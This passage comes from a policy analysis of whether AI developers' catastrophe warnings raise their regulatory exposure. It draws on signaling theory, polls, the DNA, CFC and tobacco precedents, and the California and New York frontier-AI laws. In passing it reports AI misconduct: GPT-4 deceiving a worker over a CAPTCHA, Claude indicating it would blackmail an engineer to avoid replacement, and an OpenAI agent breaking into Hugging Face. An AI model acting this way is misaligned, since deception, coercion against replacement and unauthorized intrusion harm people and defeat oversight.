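In equilibrium, the company warns only when the danger exceeds 0.7. The legislator then knows the danger is between 0.7 and 1 and sets the strictness at the midpoint, 0.85. If the company stays quiet, the legislator sets the strictness at 0.35. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the company wants a strictness of 0.6. That is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so the company has no reason to lie in either direction.

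Now suppose that the company wants rules 0.1 *stricter* than the danger warrants, perhaps because they burden its rivals. The cut-off falls to 0.3, and the legislator responds to a warning with a strictness of only 0.65. More generally,

cut-off = 0.5 + 2b

where b is how much laxer than warranted the company wants the rules to be, and is negative if it wants them stricter. Once b reaches 0.25 in either direction, no cut-off works and the legislator should ignore the company.

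Legislators therefore infer more danger from the same warning when it comes from a company that dislikes regulation. This is awkward for Anthropic, because legislators have to decide whether it gains or loses from regulation, which Sacks and Anthropic dispute, before deciding how seriously to take its warnings. On this reasoning, the signature of Meta AI's chief scientist on the July 2026 letter should have impressed legislators more than another essay by Amodei.

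Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains how a speaker can be more credible than cheap talk allows. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can convince them if able people find it easier to earn. A signal has to be easier to send for people who have the quality than for those faking it, so expense alone isn't enough.

A delayed product launch could meet that condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would gain $50 million from being believed and that a delay would cost it $80 million in sales. If the company thinks its model is safe, it would expect to lose $30 million overall by delaying. If it expects an early launch to cause $40 million in damages that it would have to pay, waiting would also save that sum, leaving it $10 million ahead. Only the worried company would delay, so observers can infer from a delay that the company is worried,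 but not that its worry is correct.

### How the three kinds of warning fare

Executives gave up almost nothing by signing the 2023 statement on extinction, and it's not obvious that signing went against their interests. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that calling AI dangerous frightens consumers but helps with fundraising, because it reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely.

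Disclosing a dangerous capability is more credible, because anyone with access to the model can check the claim, but it also advertises the model. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, the costly part was its decision not to sell the model widely, since a company that only wanted publicity could have made the announcement and launched the model too. But outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up, and a company may hold back a model for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach had much less promotional value, and it was believable mainly because Hugging Face could have contradicted it.

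Asking for a binding rule adds more to a developer's expected exposure when the request does more to raise the chance of getting the rule. If a request raises the chance of a 10-unit rule from 0.01 to 0.02, it adds 0.1 units of expected exposure, but if it raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5, it adds 2 units. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump was resisting one on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. The request therefore added fairly little exposure. By the end of November, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and asking for legislation would have added more.

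Four days after the September essay, TechRadar complained that none of the companies had identified a future model that would arrive later because of the new caution. Anthropic later delayed training, which partly answers that complaint, but only for one company. Amodei says that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

In June, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's policy proposals, as a first step "to signal our seriousness". This is a poor signal by Spence's test, because a company that wanted rules only to burden its competitors would be just as willing to pay for lobbying. The training delay is better evidence of seriousness, because a company that slows down alone helps its competitors.

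### Whether warnings change what the public wants

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the same warning affects support for regulation differently when it comes from an AI executive rather than someone else. Less direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,200 Americans, which varied the tone of appeals about extinction risk but not the speaker. Both fearful and hopeful appeals raised support for regulating AI, and the hopeful ones raised it most.

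Focus groups provide the closest thing to a test of the executives as messengers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one in late July and one in August, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face breach and reported "a sizable persuasive effect" without giving figures.

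The researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time, including adding an acknowledgement that the risks sound like Hollywood, so the breach may not fully explain the result. The July groups also supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. At least for these participants, an executive's warning was not very persuasive, and their support for the policies did not depend on it.

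Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages that didn't name any executives. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mainly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a warning about biological weapons may reach people who aren't moved by talk of extinction. Because this method only ranks the messages against each other, it can't show whether even the best one would increase support for a law, and an existential message might come last and still persuade some people.

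Polls show high demand for caution before and after the warnings of autumn 2026. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* give figures for 2025. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an Economist/YouGov poll from spring 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers a survey of 2,140 adults that began twelve days after Amodei's September essay.

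| Date | What the poll asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Should companies build AI slowly and get it right, or quickly and accept mistakes? | 77% slowly, 23% quickly | Axios |
| July–August 2025 | Support for a temporary pause, which "some experts have proposed", on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% in favour, 16% opposed | Verasight |
| May 2026 | Is AI development moving too fast? | 71% too fast | Tech Newsday |
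| September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Labow |

The figure after Amodei's essay is 7 points lower than May's. Different organisations ran the two polls and worded their questions differently, so the difference doesn't show that support for caution fell. But a large surge in public concern would probably have been visible. There was also limited room for one, since most people already thought AI was moving too fast.

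Small changes in wording can matter more than any plausible effect of a warning. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 57 per cent of voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent would if the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. After the open letter of 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about a pause on some AI research, telling respondents that some technology leaders supported the letter and others disagreed. It estimated support at 51 per cent, against 58 to 61 per cent in YouGov's versions of the question. Telling respondents that industry leaders were divided may not explain the gap, because one of YouGov's versions also mentioned the opposing side and still found 60 per cent in favour.

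In a 2023 national survey reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who saw more risk in AI tended to support more regulation, while those who trusted AI companies tended to support less. These are correlations, but they suggest that a warning might increase demand for rules by making AI look more dangerous. It might also make the company that issued it look more responsible, and the extra trust could offset some of that demand.

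The companies haven't earned much of that trust so far. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults in June about the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves. Forty-three per cent thought the proposals were meant mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. Yet 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky system, which is close to what Amodei had proposed that month. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent thought AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power. Many Americans evidently suspect the companies' motives but still want strict rules.

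It's also unclear how much of the demand for caution concerns catastrophe. Just Capital (2026) asked supporters of a pause which concern they most wanted it to address. Twenty per cent chose AI safety, including loss of control and harm caused by AI, and 21 per cent chose data privacy and security. But Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, so most adults seem to share the concern behind the companies' warnings, even if the warnings didn't cause it.

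### Why a company would speak anyway

The obvious objection is that a company would keep quiet if it expected rules that would hurt it. Most businesses in that position have cast doubt on the danger, like the cigarette companies Kayser-Bril describes. If AI companies behave differently, perhaps they expect to gain.

Many leaders of technology companies have behaved as the objection predicts. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu, was the only industry representative among the Chinese signatories of a 2024 statement on catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). At least one major executive privately believed that warnings raise exposure. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) recounts a 2014 meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg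 tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he feared lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook could do harm with AI.

The simplest explanation for why some companies do warn is that their leaders believe what they say. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, years before Anthropic was founded, so neither had an AI company of his own to protect. Sincerity explains less well why Altman's warnings have varied so much. His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was criticising "doomers" for their "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". A company that believed in the danger but had also begun to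 worry about regulation would behave roughly this way.

A reputation for caution helps a company recruit, which may offset some of the extra exposure, and it can influence competitors. Amodei describes telling new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practices, and that customers and the media can have a similar influence. If this works, it reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful, even without a law. Amodei adds that publishing detailed risk analyses should "improve the quality of societal oversight". A company that wants more oversight issues warnings partly to make regulation more likely.

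Some defenders argue instead that the companies expect rules whatever they say. This would make warning rational, but it undermines the claim that warnings raise exposure. Suppose a law already has a 0.9 chance of passing and would cost the company 10 units, for an exposure of 9. A warning can raise the chance by at most 0.1, so exposure falls if warning also gives the company enough influence over the text to cut the cost by more than a tenth. Such a company has good reason to warn, and the result would look much like the regulatory capture that Sacks describes.

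### Predictions

If warnings raise exposure, the following should be true:

- Legislators quote company statements to justify bills, and some of the bills go well beyond what the speakers wanted, as the Sanders–Casar proposal to ban superintelligent AI goes beyond anything Amodei has requested.
- Provisions added after a warning cost the companies that issued it more than any provisions they managed to remove.
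- Executives who fear a costly bill warn less as it nears a vote, and companies that oppose regulation try to discredit the warnings of those that don't.
- Agencies and courts use a company's warnings against it, or treat it more harshly than comparable companies that kept quiet.
- Shares in AI developers fall when a warning makes regulation more likely and reveals nothing new about a model's abilities.

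Bills that appear after incidents, and would have appeared whatever the companies had said, would count against the view that warnings raise exposure. So would laws that consistently place a lighter burden on the companies that gave warnings than the proposals already under discussion would have.

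## What happened when other industries warned about themselves

Others asked for rules on their own work before AI developers did. Molecular biologists did so in 1974, the chemical company DuPont in 1986 and the cigarette maker Philip Morris from about 2001. Legislators and regulators have since had decades to respond, which is long enough to check what rules followed and who paid for them.

### Recombinant DNA

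In 1974, a group of biologists including Paul Berg warned that recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, might create new biological hazards. Scientists voluntarily halted such work at Berg's urging, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume it. They kept the ban on the most worrying experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to set safety levels for the rest. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. NIH issued guidelines in June 1976, but they applied only to research it funded.

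The scientists left Asilomar believing they had calmed the public, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject began printing scare headlines. Two months later Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings. He then sponsored a bill under which a federal commission would license laboratories, inspect them and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported at the time. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill of its own. The governor vetoed it in the summer of 1977, but only after what Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) calls "furious lobbying" by biologists.

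The evidence suggests that the scientists' warning at Asilomar nearly led to a federal statute. None passed, and people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists who speak up can regulate themselves, but the evidence for that is weaker. No accident had happened, so Congress had little to react to except the scientists' statements. The timing is therefore more informative about the warning's effect than it is for AI, where warnings and incidents arrived together.

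The evidence that the warning also averted a statute is mixed. The guidelines gave Congress a working set of safety standards, and most of the 1977 bills would have extended those standards to laboratories that NIH did not fund. A legislator could reasonably have decided that this extension wasn't worth a long fight. But Xconomy attributes the bill's death in a House committee partly to animosity between the committee's chair and the chair of the subcommittee shaping it. To the extent that animosity killed the bill, its failure is weak evidence about the merits of self-regulation. The biologists' exposure also rose even though the law failed, because exposure is the regulation a field can expect. In early 1977 they had good reason to expect federal licensing, which hardly anyone had been discussing before 1974.

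Universities did try to shape the outcome. The Harvard Crimson reported in June 1978 that Harvard had lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules. Harvard withdrew its support for one House bill after an amendment softened the language on federal standards. Representative Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, a clear example of attempted regulatory capture. Congressional staff complained of procedural errors in the draft, and none of the competing bills became law.

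The best evidence against regulatory capture is how the people who gave the warning behaved. They interrupted their own research, had no product that a licensing law would protect, and spent much of the next three years fighting the bills that followed. Researchers did benefit in the end, since they kept working under guidelines that scientists had largely written. But according to Distillations, Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977 that the halt had been right "in that time and place" and that he was unsure whether he would make the same choice again.

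### Chlorofluorocarbons

In 1974, two University of California chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the original warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. The warning did not come from DuPont, which had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also lobbied for delay. Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, cites a 1975 trade magazine in which the chair of DuPont's board called the theory "a science fiction tale".

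The decline of CFC spray cans in the US explains much of DuPont's later behaviour. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how consumer pressure and then federal rules drove CFCs out of American spray cans, while European governments let their own producers carry on. DuPont and other US manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of the American ban. It also left them with spare capacity, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade.

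In the early 1980s the scientific case against CFCs seemed to weaken, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were available. In 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's own scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would cause significant damage, and officials at DuPont and its trade association came to believe that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits.

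DuPont was therefore choosing between two kinds of regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required only a 50 per cent cut by 2000, and it applied to the European producers that the earlier ban had not covered. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported that ozone loss had spread to the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

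The limits were also likely to create a market for substitutes. DuPont expected these to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers could tolerate the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. For example, using invented numbers, if a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3 per cent, to the cost. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the large chemical companies were joint winners and that small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers.

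A DuPont official testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but the company had already made its commercial calculation in 1986. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) places the expiry of the CFC patents in the 1940s, so the popular cynical explanation that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out is wrong or at least badly dated.

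DuPont lost control of much of what happened after 1987, which is the strongest evidence against a simple capture story. In 1990 Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs, which took some of the extra revenue that scarcity would have brought. It also limited HCFCs, a family of less damaging substitutes with which DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. Electronics manufacturers, who bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for a replacement. DuPont probably still did better than it would have under a strict American ban. The rule also dealt with a real danger, so it doesn't meet Wei and colleagues' criterion that capture must go against the public interest.

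Irving Shapiro, DuPont's chairman in the 1970s, had described the general strategy after helping Congress draft a 1976 law on toxic chemicals. He said the bill was "a lot better than it would have been" had the industry fought to the death. In terms of the exposure formula, he accepted a high probability of regulation in exchange for a lower cost.

### Tobacco

Philip Morris asked for regulation long after scientists had established that smoking was harmful. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 2000, Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018). The same year, the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not regulate tobacco without authority from Congress, and Philip Morris soon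 began lobbying Congress to grant it.

McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched internal documents made available through litigation. They found that Philip Morris hoped to improve its position in court and repair an image that was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. UCSF (2005) reported that the company's market research found 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

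Some competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand, and analysts quoted in NBC News' *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume* largely agreed. Philip Morris had half the market and could absorb compliance costs more easily, and limits on advertising would make it harder for other companies to win over its customers. Reynolds American, which made Camel, said the bill "restricts our ability to compete". Its subsidiary R.J. Reynolds later called it the most anti-competitive bill in decades, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

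Three decades after the DNA bill, Kennedy was a lead sponsor of this one too, and Congress passed it in June 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) lists what the industry got. Products on sale by 15 February 2007 did not need FDA approval, while most later ones did. The FDA could not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, and states could not set their own product standards. Glantz and colleagues thought that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing order and Philip Morris was at the top of it.

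The market figures give the "monopoly" prediction only modest support:

- In 2008, the year before the law, Philip Morris had 50.7 per cent of US cigarette sales and Marlboro alone had 41.6 per cent, by the figures of its parent company, Altria.
- Marlboro had 41.8 per cent in 2009, though that figure comes from a different tracking service, and reached a record in 2010.
- In the second quarter of 2026, discount brands from companies outside the three largest manufacturers had 16.0 per cent of the market, up 0.7 points in a year, according to Altria's *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026).

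Marlboro remained the leading brand, but it was already gaining share before the law, and a large increase in the federal cigarette tax in 2009 affected prices at the same time. Seventeen years later, small manufacturers still sell roughly one in six cigarettes.

The law has protected Altria even less in e-cigarettes, which also need FDA approval. Altria's chief executive told investors that illicit products make up more than 70 per cent of that category, according to the trade publication CSP Daily News. Companies that seek approval, which is expensive, compete with many that sell without seeking it.

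The law's text also contains strong evidence against the capture story. It restored the power of states and cities to restrict cigarette advertising, which a 1965 law had taken away, greatly benefiting the industry. It also banned most flavourings, though not menthol, and required large pictorial warnings on packets. Over 1,000 health and religious groups supported it, according to the Congressional Record (2009). Yandle's theory predicts that kind of alliance, but these groups had wanted FDA regulation for their own reasons and got much of it.

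Some of those costs never materialized. Cigarette companies challenged the pictorial warnings, and an appeals court struck them down in 2012. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* (2023) reports that the FDA wrote new ones in 2020 and that litigation was still delaying them at the end of 2022. An estimate of the law's cost based on its text when it passed would therefore have been too high.

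### How far the cases carry to AI

Three famous cases are a biased sample, since few people write histories of companies that asked for rules and got no answer. They also differ from one another, and from AI, in ways that affect who gains:

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Tobacco | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the speaker have a substitute to sell? | No | Yes, though not yet in production | Perhaps; analysts thought Philip Morris led on lower-risk products | Mostly no |
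| Had science established the harm? | No | Partly in 1986, firmly by 1988 | Yes, for decades | Security breaches yes, catastrophe no |
| Did rivals face the same rule? | Only if NIH funded them | Yes, under the treaty | Yes, but it weighed more on new products | Only in part; a US law can't control what Chinese developers train |

The DuPont case is the least applicable to AI. DuPont could support a ban because it expected to sell customers a more expensive replacement. An AI developer that asks the government to block unsafe models is asking for limits on its main product and has no substitute to sell. The comparison would be closer if one company learned to build demonstrably safer models that cost more and that competitors could not match. A rule requiring such models would then benefit that company, as the Montreal Protocol was supposed to benefit DuPont.

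Philip Morris better illustrates the fear that regulation will preserve companies' current market positions. But its advantage came largely from an exemption for products already on sale. Cigarette brands can stay popular for half a century with little change, whereas AI models are out of date within months, so an exemption for existing models would be worth little. The leading developer would have to submit its next model for approval like everyone else. It could still gain from fixed compliance costs, or from rules that slow every company equally.

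Tobacco also shows how companies can benefit later from supporting a bill early. Glantz and colleagues complained that health groups had negotiated the bill's basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to dominate Washington, and did not reopen them after the 2008 election made a stricter law possible. The same could happen with AI legislation in 2027 if the new Congress starts from drafts that companies helped shape under the old one.

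In terms of proof, AI is most like recombinant DNA. In both cases, experts warned of a disaster that had not happened, and their warnings carried weight because they understood the technology best. Two differences make another Asilomar less likely. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, whereas the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 had no comparable penalty. The biologists' fears also faded as research continued without an accident, while AI developers have had to report real breaches. Congress was satisfied with guidelines in 1978, but it might not be after another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

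DuPont's experience with spray cans applies most directly to competition between companies under different rules. The American ban shrank DuPont's home market while European producers kept theirs, and DuPont later supported international limits. American AI developers have a similar reason to prefer international rules, and the employees' letter of July 2026 asked for an international effort. But fewer than half a dozen major producers dominated CFC production, and making the substitutes took hundreds of millions of dollars in capital. Anyone can copy a downloadable AI model for almost nothing, so enforcement may look more like the FDA's trouble with e-cigarettes, where companies that obey the rules compete with sellers that ignore them.

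## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI models, and none of them had one in 2023. All three laws are less strict than the first bill of this kind, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The new laws suggest that warnings raised developers' exposure, although companies also seem to have got gentler rules than they might have faced. Deciding between these readings requires knowing who supported the laws and who wanted the stricter provisions removed.

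### SB 1047 and the use of company warnings

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Altman had testified to the US Senate almost nine months earlier, and no AI disaster had happened in between. The bill covered models larger than any that then existed. Like the senators who took up recombinant DNA in 1975, California's legislators were responding to predictions, so SB 1047 is a better test of the effect of warnings than anything proposed after the breaches of 2026.

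Under the early text, before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a mass-casualty weapon. A developer that claimed to have ruled them out had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that made no such claim could still train its model, but only with strong security, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

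Committee staff relied heavily on what the companies had said. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction and named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among its signatories. It also quoted Altman's testimony that safety testing before release was "vital", and noted that seven leading companies had promised the White House similar safeguards in July 2023. When Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote that the threats behind the bill had "no basis in reality", the staff replied that industry leaders and prominent academics had clearly and publicly said the opposite.

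That reply is good evidence that warnings raise exposure. An industry group made the usual argument against early regulation, that the danger was imaginary, and staff answered with the industry's own warnings. The warnings also raised exposure for companies that had never issued one.

In June the bill reached the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) begins with an open letter from current and former employees of frontier companies, who wrote that "AI companies themselves have acknowledged these risks" and that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The employees used their employers' warnings to argue that the employers could not be trusted to regulate themselves. The committee repeated the letter's phrase about human extinction when it explained the bill's purpose.

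The committee then made the bill stricter. It removed an exemption for developers that judged their own models harmless, and it required outside audits from 2028. It also changed an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models to a plain prohibition. But it narrowed the shutdown duty to copies of a model that the developer controls, which addressed a complaint from people who publish open models.

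In August Wiener amended the bill again, partly in response to requests from Anthropic. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". They could face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Other changes made the bill stricter, such as a new duty to publish safety protocols and audit reports with sensitive details removed. The final text also brought the first audits forward to 2026.

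The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), Anthropic and Elon Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Meta and Democratic leaders in Congress opposed it. CalMatters (2024) also listed Google as an opponent. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, so a general warning evidently did not commit a company to supporting a particular bill.

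### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he agreed in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill focused on the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, applied strict standards even to basic uses of large models, and was not based on enough evidence about where AI was heading.

Newsom then commissioned a report from an expert group whose three leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Weeks later Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to include many of the report's recommendations, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported.

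The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text Newsom vetoed, with SB 53. The details of SB 53 come from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated two days before the bill's final vote.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty and liability | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable; the attorney general may seek damages | Publish a safety framework and follow it; the developer chooses its own standards |
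| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut a model down before it starts training | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Transparency | Publish the safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Publish the framework, and a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
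| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The most important provision of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped was the duty of care. It would have let California's attorney general argue in court that a developer's safeguards were inadequate. Under SB 53, a developer may choose weak safeguards as long as it describes them honestly and does what it described. These requirements were close to existing practice, and Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would "formalize practices" the company already followed.

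By September, legislators had weakened SB 53 by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropping protection for contractors. The committee attributed these changes to opponents' concerns. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor's office also helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

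The two penalties are hard to compare because they have different triggers. SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. But those penalties would have required harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows a fine when a developer fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". A developer whose models never hurt anyone could therefore pay more in fines under SB 53, although it would have paid far more under SB 1047 after a disaster.

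The incident rules differ in what they cover as well as in speed. SB 1047 covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 generally counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 would probably have met SB 1047's definition. It might qualify under SB 53 only through a narrower clause on models that deceive their developers, and that clause excludes tests designed to provoke the deception.

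SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company now takes a legal risk if it exaggerates a new model's danger to attract attention or plays the danger down. The rule probably does not cover general remarks about AI and extinction, because it concerns the developer's own models.

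The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, according to the provisional count in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis prepared for senators before their final vote. The Senate then gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

### From warnings to test results

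Committee staff cited the extinction statement again in 2025, this time alongside developers' own test results. The Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes an OpenAI test in which GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA. In an Anthropic test, which staff called "even more troubling", Claude learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, then indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. Both companies had published these results voluntarily, in the kind of document SB 53 would require.

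Such results are more useful to a legislator drafting a transparency law than a statement about extinction, because they describe something that happened and suggest that developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. The governor's expert group illustrated the second point with the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about lung cancer. Kayser-Bril also compares AI companies with tobacco companies, but to argue that catastrophe talk prevents regulation. In California, the comparison was used to argue for making developers disclose their risk assessments.

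Much of the case for SB 53 would have remained if the companies had published nothing, however, because staff had plenty of material from elsewhere. They cited a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In a 2022 experiment they also cited, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and it produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours.

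### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course in less time. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then waited until near the deadline to act on it.

According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the June text of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These fines equal the maximum penalties under SB 1047 for a model at that bill's $100 million threshold. The June text also required developers to publish safety plans before releasing their models and to report incidents within 72 hours.

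Hochul's proposed amendments were "a complete rewrite", according to City & State New York (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that she had threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's law. After a stalemate, they agreed on a law slightly stronger than California's. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, creates a state office to monitor AI development, and requires safety plans to explain how developers will handle various risks. In exchange, it cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and no longer requires developers to publish their plans before release. It also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

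Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The agreed changes to the act needed a second bill, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

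There is less evidence in New York than in California that company warnings mattered. Explaining her decision to sign the bill, Hochul wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". The warnings of 2023 preceded the bill, but so did SB 1047, which gave New York's legislators an example of what such a law might contain. By December they also had a signed California law to copy.

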